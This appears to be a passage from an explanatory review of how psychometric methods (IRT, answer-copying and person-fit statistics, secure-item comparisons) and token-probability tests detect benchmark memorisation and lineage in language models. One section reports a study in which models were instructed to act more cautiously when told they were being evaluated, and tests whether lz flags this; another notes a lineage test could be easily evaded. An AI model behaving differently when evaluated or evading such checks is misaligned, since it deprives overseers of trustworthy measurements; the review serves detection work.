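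Language models can look uncorrelated under an IRT model without being independent. When Jo and colleagues fitted the IRT model to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between them looked like noise. As they added models from other developers, correlations among OpenAI's models appeared. When all the data came from one developer's models, their shared habits had been counted as properties of the questions. Similarly, 40 random forests (a simpler type of prediction program) trained on the same income data looked unrelated until Jo and colleagues added other types of program.

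A more flexible baseline can make this worse. Jo and colleagues proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement without any dependence between models. In the extreme case, every question has a hidden type that fixes each model's answer, which leaves nothing for copying to explain. Investigators therefore must decide in advance which shared causes the baseline should include. A test of lineage should account for tempting wrong options but not for membership of a model family, so it makes sense to calibrate the baseline without the two models being tested and their known relatives.

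Comparing pairs of models within a family with equally accurate pairs from different families also removes what all models share. This works only if the families are known, though they can sometimes be seen in the answers. On the Hugging Face data, an IRT model with two abilities separated the language models into two clusters that seemed to follow their developers and families more than the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that some real dependence remains in that data.

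To look for memorisation, an investigator could compare two models' agreement on public items with their agreement on matched new ones. Tempting options and common ancestry should raise agreement on both sets, while remembered wrong answers should raise it only on the public set. Suppose the models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the public items they both miss and 50% of the new ones. With 200 shared errors in each set, the difference is only two standard errors. Reaching the 0.1% limit would take about 470 shared errors in each set. If both models miss the same 10% of items, the investigator would have to write about 4,700 new items. The comparison would also miss every correct answer the models had memorised, because it includes only items that both get wrong.

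### Testing whether one model derives from another

Agreement between models is more useful for establishing whether one model was made by adapting another. Companies care about this because their licences may restrict such adaptations.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares the next token that models produce after random short prompts with no obvious continuation. It measures how often a suspect model agrees with its possible parent, the model it may be derived from, and with a set of unrelated control models. To be identified as derived from the parent, the suspect must agree with it significantly more often than with every control. For example, if the suspect matches the parent on 500 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 400, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors.

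Across more than 600 models with up to four billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the method's flags were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. The 5% significance level accounts only for false flags that arise by chance from the choice of prompts. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two independently developed models may also agree unusually often because they trained on similar data or serve the same specialised purpose. In that case, adding prompts would make a false flag more likely.

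Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use rare wrong answers instead. They give the possible parent model 3,000 MMLU questions, each with the options in four different orders. They keep the questions on which it reliably chooses the same wrong option and an unrelated model usually does not. They then give the 40 best questions to the suspect model and score it by the share of its answers that match the parent's.

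Zhang and colleagues tested this on 770 pairs from seven groups of open models. In 98 of the pairs the models were related, and these included fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions. The table shows how much the choice of questions mattered.

| The 40 questions | Related pairs detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 14.3% |
| Random, from those the parent gets wrong | 43.9% |
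| Random, from those with a stable wrong answer that is rare elsewhere | 67.4% |
| Highest ranked | 87.8% |

In one example with the selected questions, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer as Qwen-2.5-7B, the model it derives from, on 39 of 40. The unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched Qwen-2.5-7B on only ten. On random questions the difference was much smaller, with 32 matches against 21. The method's name comes from stemmatics, the study of how manuscripts descend from one another. Scholars in that field also give little weight to changes that two scribes could easily have made independently.

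A 1% false-positive rate means that at most six of the 672 unrelated pairs were flagged. Three of the seven groups are Qwen models with similar designs and training, and they account for 96 of those pairs. If all six false flags were among these 96, the false-positive rate for closely similar but unrelated models would be about 6%. The method also assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade it, although doing so would be fairly easy when the questions come from a public benchmark.

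Comparing chosen options is also less sensitive to how a model is set up. Zhang and colleagues ran Nikolić and colleagues' method on the same pairs and detected 81.6% of related pairs when every model received plain text, but only 19.4% when chat models received their usual formatting.

Their results do not show whether agreement can reveal that one model was trained on another's outputs. The benchmark includes models trained this way, but counts each as related to its base model and not to the model that produced the outputs.

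*ErrorTrace* (Zang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) also identifies model families from their error patterns. Its method identified the family correctly for 85% of 27 base models that were not used in training, and it traced 34 fine-tuned, pruned and merged models.

Shared errors can also suggest an unannounced connection between two models. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different answers to only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. One model may derive from the other, both may derive from a third, or the leaderboard may have recorded the same answers twice.

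### Why copying indices suit lineage better than memorisation

Investigators testing whether one model was derived from another can record the suspected parent's mistakes and look for the same unusual wrong answers in the other model. A benchmark's answer key contains few or no wrong answers to match. Investigators can also choose questions after studying the suspected parent, or write new ones, because inherited tendencies extend beyond any single benchmark, whereas memorisation of a benchmark shows up mainly on its own items.

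The false-positive rate is also easier to check. Developers of open models often state which base model they used, so researchers can test a method on pairs known to be related or unrelated. Few models have an equally clear record of which benchmark items were in their training data.

Common ancestry can lead two models to give the same wrong answers, which complicates a test for memorisation but is what a lineage test is meant to detect. Agreement alone does not show that either model memorised a benchmark. It also does not show which model came first, though release dates or development records may. A lineage test can still help investigators test for memorisation by identifying close relatives among the calibration models, so that they do not count those models as independent.

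## Can scores on secure items reveal prior knowledge of exposed ones?

Answer-copying indices compare a model's answers with another model's or with an answer key. An investigator can instead compare a model with itself. They estimate its ability from secure items, which it cannot have seen before the test, and use that estimate to predict how many exposed items it should answer correctly. A score much higher than predicted suggests prior knowledge.

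Smith and Davis-Becker did this by seeding new questions into a leaked certification exam. *Detecting Candidate Preknowledge of Items Using A Predictive Checking Method* (Wang, 2016) describes the general design. The secure items can be unscored trial questions or items that few people have seen. The suspect items can be ones the testing agency has found online or those with the highest exposure rates. For a language model, the suspect items are usually a public benchmark, and the secure ones are questions written after the model's training ended.

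The ability estimate comes from the secure items, so memorised answers to exposed items do not raise it, whereas they did when omega compared a model's answers with a correct answer key.

### How large a gap is suspicious?

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 secure items correctly, and 75 of 100 exposed items of the same difficulty. If its true chance of answering such an item correctly is 0.6, its score on the exposed set has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 4.9. The gap of 15 is 3.1 standard deviations, and a model with no prior knowledge of the exposed items would show a gap at least this large about once in 900 tests.

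But the 0.6 is an estimate from only 100 answers, so it has the same standard error as the other score. The standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is √(4.9² + 4.9²) = 6.9, which makes the gap only 2.2 standard deviations. A clean model would show a gap at least this large about once in 65 tests. At a false-positive limit of 1%, an investigator would therefore flag this model only if they treated its ability as known and ignored the uncertainty in the estimate.

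Wang's predictive checking method uses simulation to account for uncertainty about the test-taker's ability. It draws many plausible ability values based on the answers to secure items, simulates a score on the suspect items for each value, and compares the actual score with the simulated scores. In Wang's simulations, the false-positive rate stayed close to or below the intended level, and the method worked well when a moderate to large share of the suspect items had leaked.

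Adding exposed items helps little if the secure set stays small. With 100 secure items, a gap of 15 percentage points cannot exceed 3.1 standard deviations, however many exposed items there are. If the two sets are the same size, each needs about 204 items for such a gap to reach the 0.1% limit. Secure items are also expensive. According to Wang, ETS stated in a 1990s legal case that one good item cost about $1,000 to produce.

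The gap also estimates score inflation, which a canary string or a DyePack match does not. In the example, the estimate is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 29. If the model has a 0.6 chance of correctly answering an item it has not memorised, 15 extra correct answers would mean it has memorised about 37 or 38 of the 100.

A strong model gains less from memorising answers. If its true accuracy is 95%, memorising every exposed answer adds only five points, which is 1.6 standard deviations of the difference in scores when each set has 100 items. The test would usually miss this memorisation, though the inflation would also be small.

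### Sinharay's likelihood-ratio statistic

Two sets of real items are rarely equally difficult, so investigators usually compare abilities instead of raw scores. Sinharay (2017), in *Detection of Item Preknowledge Using Likelihood Ratio Test and Score Test*, proposed a statistic for this. The investigator estimates ability three times: from the secure items (θ̂₁), from the suspect items (θ̂₂) and from all of them together (θ̂). With l for the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers at a given ability, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

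Λ = 2 × [l(θ̂₁; secure) + l(θ̂₂; suspect) − l(θ̂; all)]

Two separate abilities always fit the answers at least as well as one, so Λ is never negative. It is large when a single ability fits much worse than two. The signed version is √Λ if the suspect items give the higher ability and −√Λ if they give the lower one. When ability is the same on both sets, the signed version follows the standard normal distribution on long tests.

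Under the one-parameter model with every item at difficulty 0, the language model in the example has an ability of log(60/40) = 0.41 on the secure items, log(75/25) = 1.10 on the exposed ones and 0.73 overall. The three log-likelihoods are −67.30, −56.23 and −126.12, so Λ = 2 × 2.58 = 5.16 and the signed statistic is 2.27, close to the 2.2 from the simpler calculation.

The Wald statistic is a quicker alternative. It divides the difference between the two abilities by its standard error, here 0.69/0.31, or about 2.2. Sinharay and Jensen (2018), in *Higher-Order Asymptotics and Its Application*, developed a modified likelihood-ratio statistic that was somewhat more accurate than the older statistics in three simulations.

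*Documentation for the ScoreDiff R Function* (Sinharay, 2019) provides software for all three, with simulated data for 1,644 candidates and 170 items, the same size as the data set from a real exam from which 61 items had leaked. One simulated candidate has an ability of 2.57 on the suspect items and 1.46 on the others, yet the signed statistic is only 1.47. Another has abilities of −0.46 and −0.79, a gap less than a third as large, and a statistic of 1.05. Most items are too easy for the first candidate, so they give only a rough estimate of such a high ability. An old benchmark would give a similarly rough estimate for a leading language model, for the same reason.

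### A probability that changes with each answer

McLeod, Lewis and Thissen (2003), in *A Bayesian method for the detection of item preknowledge*, proposed updating the probability of preknowledge after each answer in an adaptive test. Their method combines each item's IRT parameters with a model of how likely the item is to have been memorised.

In a simple version, let P be an honest candidate's chance of answering an item correctly, and m the chance that a candidate with preknowledge has memorised it. The second candidate's chance of a correct answer is m + (1 − m)P. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer multiplies the odds of preknowledge by

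(m + (1 − m)P) / P

and a wrong answer multiplies them by 1 − m.

Suppose 5% of candidates have preknowledge, so the odds start at 1 to 19. With m = 0.5 and a hard item on which P = 0.3, a correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.3 = 2.17. Five correct answers on such items multiply them by about 48, which raises the probability of preknowledge from 5% to 72%. A wrong answer on a sixth lowers it to 56%. On an easy item with P = 0.9, a correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1.06. The candidate's ability is uncertain, so a full calculation has to average over its possible values.

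An investigator could adapt this to language models by setting m higher for items with many copies on the web. The starting odds are hard to choose because nobody knows what share of models have memorised part of the benchmark. If half of them had, the same five answers would give a probability of 98% instead of 72%.

### When the list of leaked items is wrong

All these methods need a list of suspect items. Dmitry Belov of the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) used simulations to compare eight statistics for detecting preknowledge. LSAC's *Test Security* reports that he varied the type of test, the abilities of the cheating candidates and the accuracy of the list. Errors in the list did the most harm to all eight statistics. Such errors are hard to avoid because different groups of candidates may know different items.

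*Which Statistic Should Be Used to Detect Item Preknowledge* compared eight statistics that rely on a known list of exposed items, and Belov's posterior shift statistic performed best on average. Sinharay's statistic has the advantage that its distribution among honest candidates is known.

Mistaking even a few exposed items for secure ones can greatly reduce the score gap between the two groups. Suppose a test-taker has memorised 40 answers, all from the 100 suspect items, and has a 0.6 chance on every other item. The expected scores are 76 on the suspect items and 60 on the 100 secure ones. If ten of the 40 were on the secure list by mistake, the expected scores would be 72 and 64. Misplacing a quarter of the memorised items halves the gap, because each misplaced item lowers the suspect score and raises the secure one.

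Demirkaya (2022), in *Detecting examinees with item pre-knowledge in computer based large-scale assessment*, developed two statistics that also use response times, for cases where the list of exposed items is uncertain. They were only as powerful as the existing likelihood-ratio method. Demirkaya also tried ordering items by exposure rate and looking for a point where a candidate's performance changes. This worked when the heavily used items were the ones that had leaked. Ordering a benchmark's items by their number of copies on the web might work similarly, though a low count is weak evidence that a model has not seen an item.

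If there is no list of exposed items, the answers may suggest one. Candidates who have seen the same leaked questions tend to get all of them right, so results on those questions are more strongly correlated than ability explains. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* uses this excess correlation, called local dependence, to find suspicious items before looking for suspicious candidates. With language models, the method could also flag groups of items that test the same specialised skill, since some models are trained heavily on one subject.

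### Person-fit statistics

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is, given their estimated ability. It requires neither a list of exposed items nor any secure items. Someone who misses easy items but gets difficult ones right has an unusual pattern, and one possible reason is that they memorised some of the difficult answers.

The most widely used of these statistics is lz, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced in 1985. It takes the log-likelihood of the answers, subtracts the value expected at the test-taker's ability, and divides by the standard deviation. With xᵢ = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this simplifies to

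lz = Σ(xᵢ − Pᵢ)wᵢ / √(ΣPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)wᵢ²), where wᵢ = log(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ))

The weight wᵢ is positive for items the test-taker should get right and negative for items they should get wrong. Missing an easy item or answering a hard one correctly therefore lowers lz. *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\* for Identifying Effortful Respondents* flags people as not making an effort if their value is below −1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate.

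That threshold is correct only if the true ability is known. An ability estimate from the same answers fits them too well, which makes lz vary less than a standard normal variable and leads to too few flags. In 2001 Snijders found a correction, and Sinharay (2026), in *Corrected Version of "Simplicity Above Elegance*", derived it in a simpler way. The variance under the square root becomes

ΣPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)wᵢ² − (ΣPᵢ′wᵢ)² / I

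where Pᵢ′ is the slope of the item's curve at the estimated ability and I is the total information in the test. The corrected statistic is lz*. Wang notes that it still departs from the normal distribution in adaptive tests.

The table shows lz* for a test of 20 easy items (difficulty −1) and 20 hard ones (difficulty 1), under the one-parameter model. The test-taker's true ability is 0, and the scores are typical for each case.

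| Memorised answers | Easy items right | Hard items right | Estimated ability | lz* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 hard | 15 | 13 | 1.1 | −2.3 |
| 10 easy and 10 hard | 17 | 13 | 1.4 | −1.2 |

In the second row, the uncorrected lz is −1.9, so the correction lowers the probability of such a result from 3.1% to 1.1%. The third test-taker has memorised twice as many answers but has a more ordinary response pattern, because those answers cover easy items as well as hard ones.

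A test-taker who has memorised all 40 answers gets a perfect score, as an extremely able one would. A perfect score has no finite ability estimate, but if the investigator caps ability at 4, the person-fit statistic lz is about +1.0, a better fit than average. No statistic based only on right and wrong answers to these items can distinguish memorisation from high ability. Secure items can, because a memoriser of ability 0 will get only about half of a similar new set right.

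*Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* (2025) shows that lz is equivalent to a test against random answering, so it is most sensitive to guessing and less sensitive to memorisation.

### Person-fit evidence from language models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested lz as a way to detect language models that change their behaviour during an evaluation. They told models in a system prompt (standing instructions) that this was an evaluation and that they should be as cautious as possible. The test was 196 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, where refusing counts as the correct answer. Extra caution therefore raises the score, as memorisation does.

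The instruction applied to all requests, only to requests in the model's weakest category, or only to requests that contained a trigger phrase. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the threshold so that lz flagged 10% of 171 models without the instruction, which avoids relying on the normal distribution.

| Where the model became more cautious | Runs flagged by lz |
|---|---|
| Its weakest category | 90% |
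| Requests with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| All requests | 35% |

Changing all the answers raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69, but many patterns still looked normal. The selective changes raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. A second check compared each model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. It detected 84% of the runs in which caution applied to all requests. Together, the two checks detected 94% to 97% of runs in each of the three conditions.

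By analogy, lz could detect that a model has memorised part of a benchmark, but would often miss a model that has memorised all of it. Even for partial memorisation, the figures of 90% and 97% are probably too optimistic. A model told to be cautious in its weakest category passes items it would normally fail, whereas memorised items may be spread across all levels of difficulty, as in the third row of the earlier table. The threshold would also flag about ten out of 100 clean models.

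The second check is hard to adapt to language models because a contaminated model usually has no ability estimate from before it saw the benchmark. An older version from the same developer may score lower simply because it is a weaker model. Scores on secure items can provide the missing baseline.

Misfit has causes other than memorisation. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* describes two response profiles among 71 models answering medical questions, and accuracy depends on question difficulty in only one of them. Memorisation could produce the other profile, but so could guessing or sensitivity to question format.

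Some misfit comes from the test itself. The same study fitted a separate IRT model to each of 11 medical topics and kept only 645 of its 1,100 questions, because the rest did not measure the same ability as others in their topic. If such questions stay in the test, an uncontaminated language model with uneven knowledge can look suspicious.

### New benchmarks that imitate old ones

Machine-learning researchers have independently arrived at the secure-item design by writing new questions that resemble those in a public benchmark. In 2024, Scale AI created GSM1k, about 1,200 new school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

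In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) turned the comparison into a statistical test that allows for a difference in difficulty. They ran a group of reference models on both the public benchmark and a reference benchmark, then used a model's rank among them on the reference benchmark to predict its score on the public one. For example, a model with the tenth-best score on the reference benchmark is expected to get the tenth-best score on the public one. Exam programmes use the same idea, called equipercentile equating, to put two versions of a test on one scale.

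ConStat fits a smooth curve through the ranked scores, uses it to predict a model's score on the public benchmark, and subtracts that prediction from the actual score. In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, and the curve predicts 37% on the public one. The model scores 72% there, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. To estimate the uncertainty, ConStat repeats the calculation on random resamples of both the items and the reference models.

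The choice of reference benchmark determines which kind of inflation the test can find:

| Reference benchmark | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|
| The same items, reworded | The model depends on the exact wording |
| New items of the same kind | The model knows these items but not others like them |
| Another benchmark for the same task | The model does well on this benchmark but not on the task in general |

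Rewording items may not be enough to reveal memorisation. It would have revealed the inflated scores in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments but not in Singh's LeakScale, where the gain persisted after rewording. Entirely new items would have revealed the inflation in both cases. A gap between scores on the exposed benchmark and a different one is the weakest evidence, since small differences between tests can also affect the scores of models that haven't memorised answers.

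Dekoninck and colleagues ran a controlled test by fine-tuning two small models on benchmark items in many ways, producing 61 usable versions. At a 5% limit, ConStat detected 89% of the models whose gains should disappear after rewording and 98% of those whose gains should disappear on new items. The best rival methods detected 85% and 71% respectively, although most had the unrealistic advantage of thresholds tuned on items known to be clean. These figures apply to fine-tuning on a benchmark, which leaves a stronger memory than seeing a few copies early in pre-training.

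ConStat also flagged several well-known models, including Mistral-7B, Llama-3-70B and Yi-34B, as well as the top three models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. These models are now several generations old. Testing many models produces some false flags. Applying the 5% limit to 20 clean models on all 11 pairs of benchmarks in the study would produce about 11 false flags.

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as inflated performance that does not carry over to similar tests, whatever the cause. Their method therefore detects score inflation, and a model it flags may never have seen the items. A developer could produce the same inflation by repeatedly choosing the training settings that give the best benchmark score. Conversely, a model that has memorised answers it could have worked out anyway will show no inflation.

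### Are the new items equally difficult?

If new items are slightly harder than the old public ones, clean models will seem to have memorised the public ones. Suppose a clean model has a 60% chance of answering each public item correctly, and the new items are harder by 0.3 on the IRT scale. Its chance on each new item is then about 53%. With 100 items in each set, the expected gap is 1.1 standard deviations, but with 1,000 it is 3.3, enough to flag the model at the 0.1% limit. Adding items makes the measurement more precise but does not correct for the difference in difficulty.

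To match items, Scale AI's writers aimed for the same number of solution steps, similar-sized answers and the same success rate among people. This is a sensible start, but Säuberli and colleagues found that items difficult for people are not always difficult for models. Problems can also differ in ways nobody thought to match, such as how closely their wording follows common textbook exercises.

Dekoninck and colleagues use reference models because they consider equal difficulty a very strong assumption that is rarely true. Reference models make human judgments of difficulty unnecessary, but if they have also memorised the public items, those items look easier than they are and the test misses some contamination. The curve is also unreliable for a model stronger than all of the reference models, because there are no data on how the two benchmarks compare at that level.

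Using a language model to write the new items adds another risk. ConStat used GPT-4-Turbo to write about 1,000 new questions per benchmark. A model trained on GPT-4's outputs might do unusually well on these questions, which would hide some of the inflation in its public benchmark score.

The score gap between the two sets can also vary among clean models. In the example with scores of 75 and 60, suppose clean reference models score seven points higher on the exposed items on average, and their true gaps have a standard deviation of four points. Only eight of the suspect's 15 points then remain unexplained, and the standard deviation rises from 6.9 to √(6.9² + 4²) = 8.0. The suspect's gap is therefore one standard deviation above the clean average, which is no evidence of memorisation.

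The most reliable way to match two sets is to write all the items first and then choose at random which to publish. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, and the calculation of 6.9 allows for it. Singh's experiment had this advantage because every task had an exposed and an unexposed version. A benchmark's owner can get the same advantage by withholding a random part of the items from the start, though each developer that receives those items in a test may save them.

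If an old benchmark has no secret items, investigators have to write new items that imitate the public ones. They can at least check how well the new items match by testing models that finished training before the benchmark's release. If these models also score higher on the public items, the new items are harder for them, and memorisation cannot explain the difference.

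## How reliable are contamination tests when the training data are unknown?

A comparison with secure items requires new questions, which are expensive and hard to match to old ones. Machine-learning researchers have also developed tests that use the existing benchmark. Most of these measure how a model handles the benchmark's text, whereas psychometric tools use only its answers.

### Four tests and the access they need

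The most direct test is to look for text overlap by searching the training data for strings of words from each item, as Xu and colleagues did with large web collections. A long match is strong evidence of exposure, but a search for exact strings misses reworded copies. Only the developer can run this test on a closed model. Outsiders can search the web instead. A match there shows that the item was available for training, but not that the developer used it.

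Token-probability tests require access to a model's token probabilities but not to its training data. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and training on a text usually raises the probabilities of that text's tokens. One common score, Min-K% Prob, is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities of the least likely K% of an item's tokens. Suppose an item has ten tokens, K is 20, and the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. The score is −5.8. If training on the item raises these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.1, the score becomes −2.0. Anyone can calculate such scores for a model with public weights, but many commercial services return only generated text.

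The masked-option test works on closed models because it needs only ordinary prompts and replies. The investigator hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to write it. A model that knows the subject can find the right answer, but that knowledge is often not enough to reproduce the wording of a wrong one. For benchmarks without answer options, the investigator can show the beginning of an item and ask the model to complete it.

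The item-order test relies on benchmark files listing their items in a fixed order. A model trained on the file may give the original sequence a higher probability than a shuffled one. If the original order was random, then for any model not trained on the file, the chance that the original beats 99 random shuffles is 1 in 100. If the file sorts its items by topic, even a model not trained on it may give the original order a higher probability. The test needs probabilities for long passages, so it works on a closed model only if the service provides them. It also misses items that reached the training data separately, for example in blog posts.

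Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, used token-probability, masked-option and item-order tests to find uncontaminated models for an experiment. Across 14 open models and four benchmarks, the tests produced seven flags, but no two tests flagged the same model on the same benchmark. Each test may have detected a different kind of exposure, or most of the flags may be false.

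Some of the flags are weak. The item-order test was run 56 times with a 5% threshold, so chance alone should produce about three flags. It produced one, with a p-value of 4.4%. The token-probability test flagged three models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, because they scored at least as high on those questions as on a collection of Wikipedia passages. For one of the models, OLMo-7B, the two scores were equal to two decimal places. Science questions and encyclopedia text can also differ in predictability for reasons unrelated to training.

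### Memorised answers that leave no trace

A model can assign a high probability to the correct answer without having memorised it. *Assessing Contamination in Large Language Models* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) gives the example of asking for the next character in 17817817817. Many models answer 8 with near certainty, although they have probably never seen that question.

Yax and colleagues therefore look at the probabilities of the question instead. Their method, LogProber, adds up the log-probabilities from the first token to the last, divides by the question's length and fits the curve

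f(x) = −A(1 − exp(−Bx))

If the model has memorised the text, it soon predicts each new token almost perfectly, so the curve flattens early, which gives a low A and a high B. The method separated seven well-known questions about reasoning errors from seven new ones with the same structure.

They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the new questions, showing it each one 30 times. LogProber detected the training when the model learned to predict both questions and answers. It failed when the model saw the questions but learned to predict only the answers. In that case the model had memorised the answers, but the probabilities it assigned to the questions did not reveal this. Singh also trained the LeakScale adapters to predict only the answers, so a test based on the questions' probabilities could easily miss that exposure too.

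### Why two-fifths of audit results were wrong

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three newer methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used datasets that they could confirm each model had or had not trained on. Only 201 of 335 results were correct.

LLM Dataset Inference combines several token-probability scores and tests whether they are higher on the suspect items than on a reference set that the model has not seen. When no such set exists, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a generator to write artificial text as a substitute, then checks whether the suspect model's scores help to distinguish real text from artificial text.

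CoDeC puts another item from the same dataset in front of each item. The extra example usually makes the item easier to predict, but it helps less if the model was trained on the dataset. CoDeC reports the share of items that the extra example makes less probable. It counts a share above 80% as contaminated, a share below 60% as clean and anything in between as uncertain.

| Method | Correct results | Share correct |
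|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 73% |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 49% |

These totals combine results from several experiments and count uncertain results as wrong.

Zarzecki and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. One is distribution shift, where the suspect and reference items differ in some way other than exposure. The developers trained OLMo 2, a family of open models, on GSM8K's training questions but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks at all three model sizes. It used each benchmark's test questions as the reference set, and these may differ from the training questions in difficulty or style. An investigator who compares a public benchmark with badly matched secure items risks the same false positives.

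Only three of the 18 cases in this experiment were contaminated, so a rule that never flagged anything would have been right in 15. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12 and CoDeC in nine. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 13 of the 15 cases it could run on, but it flagged only one of the three contaminated ones.

The other cause is that benchmarks are small. With only 2,000 texts per set, the generator for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference wrote unconvincing continuations. A classifier that saw only the text could rank a real continuation above an artificial one 79% to 90% of the time. With generators trained on nearly the full collections, this figure fell to between 51% and 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

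LLM Dataset Inference did much better when the reference set matched the suspect items. On text from a large public collection used to train the Pythia models, it was right in 28 of 32 cases, and all four errors were misses. CoDeC flagged all 32 sets, half of which the models had never trained on. It gives some indication of whether a model has learned from a kind of dataset, but not which part of the dataset it trained on.

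Zarzecki and colleagues also tested the methods on models whose developers have not fully disclosed the training data. LLM Dataset Inference flagged GSM8K's training questions for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 but not for Google's Gemma 3, so the researchers infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on them. This is uncertain because the same method missed the MedQA training questions in all seven medical models they tested.

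### What a flag means without a clean comparison

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested six models on MMLU questions with two probes, and flagged a question if the model succeeded on either. The first probe hides a wrong option, tells the model which answer is correct, and counts a success if the reply contains at least half of the hidden option's tokens. The second hides the longest content word in the question and requires that exact word. Average success rates were 45.8% and 47.4%, and together the probes flagged 72.5% of questions, averaged over the six models.

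The study compares these rates with baselines of about 5% for the options and 0.002% for the words. The word baseline is the chance of picking the right word at random from a vocabulary, but a fluent reader can often infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Some wrong options are also easy to infer. If the visible options are "increases" and "stays the same", the hidden one is probably "decreases".

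The meaning of the 72.5% depends on how many questions a clean model would fill in. If that share is c, and the probes flag every memorised question, the share memorised is

(0.725 − c) / (1 − c)

If the probes' false positive rate, c, is 5%, the models have memorised 71% of the questions. That estimate falls to 45% if c is 50%, and to 8% if c is 70%. The study did not test the probes on new questions, so it provides no estimate of c.

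Of the six models, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partly correct options, at 76.6%, but it never reproduced an option or a word exactly. In a separate part of the study, it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, close to the rate expected from guessing. The study attributes this pattern to "distributed memorization", in which a model stores the ideas of a question without its wording. A problem with extracting the model's answers seems more likely. If the software compared the hidden option with a long written explanation, the explanation would often contain half of the option's words but would never match it exactly.

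A similar test is much more informative when it includes new items. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each mathematics problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a public benchmark, word for word, but none of 100 problems from a newer benchmark. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2% of the new ones. Llama 3.1-8B completed only 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems, so predictable wording cannot explain Qwen's result.

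The amount of text the model has to complete also matters. When Wu and colleagues showed 80% of each problem, Llama's completion rate on MATH-500 rose from 3.8% to 17.8%, and Qwen completed 5% of the new problems. Short endings are easier to guess, so investigators should show the same proportion of old and new items. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a paper on errors in this kind of test, cites a study by Ken Liu and colleagues of models that complete texts word for word without explicit training on them.

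Old items sometimes have no uncontaminated equivalent to compare them with. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* describes a test in which models guess the hidden key word in each item of four personality and values questionnaires. The researchers could not determine how often an uncontaminated model would guess correctly, so they used the tenth-percentile score among their 21 models as a rough baseline. This baseline ranged from 16% to 41% depending on the questionnaire. If even the lowest-scoring models have seen the items, it is too high and hides some memorisation.

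### When is the false-positive rate known?

Token-probability tests are a type of membership inference attack, which tries to establish whether a given text was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that researchers should judge these attacks by how many texts they identify at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did badly by that standard, even when their average accuracy looked good. Exam programmes often use a similar limit because a false accusation does serious harm.

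An investigator who sets a limit on false positives also has to know how often the test flags a clean model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) describes one way to find this rate without training new models. The data owner draws the text at random from a set of alternatives before the developer collects it. Suppose an owner draws one of 1,000 possible strings, publishes it, and later flags a model if it gives that string the highest probability of all 1,000. The draw is independent of a model that did not train on the string, so the false-positive rate is 1/1,000.

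Random canary strings meet this condition, and DyePack's random targets work on the same principle. Ordinary benchmark questions do not meet it, because nobody drew them from a list of equally suitable alternatives. An investigator can write alternatives afterwards, but a model that never saw the original may still give it a higher probability because it is better written or more typical of its subject. The paper also accepts as sound evidence extraction, in which the model reproduces the data.

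### How many items does a test need?

A test may fail to flag a model because the model is clean or because the test has too little power. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to distinguish these cases. They treat a benchmark as a mixture. If the model saw a share α of the items during training, the test scores have the distribution

Q = (1 − α) × P₀ + α × P₁

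where P₀ is the distribution for unseen items and P₁ the distribution for seen ones.

The efficacy e of a test is the difference between the average scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation on unseen items. Suppose a model fills in the hidden option for 40% of seen items and 20% of unseen items. The difference is 0.2 and the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the efficacy is 0.5.

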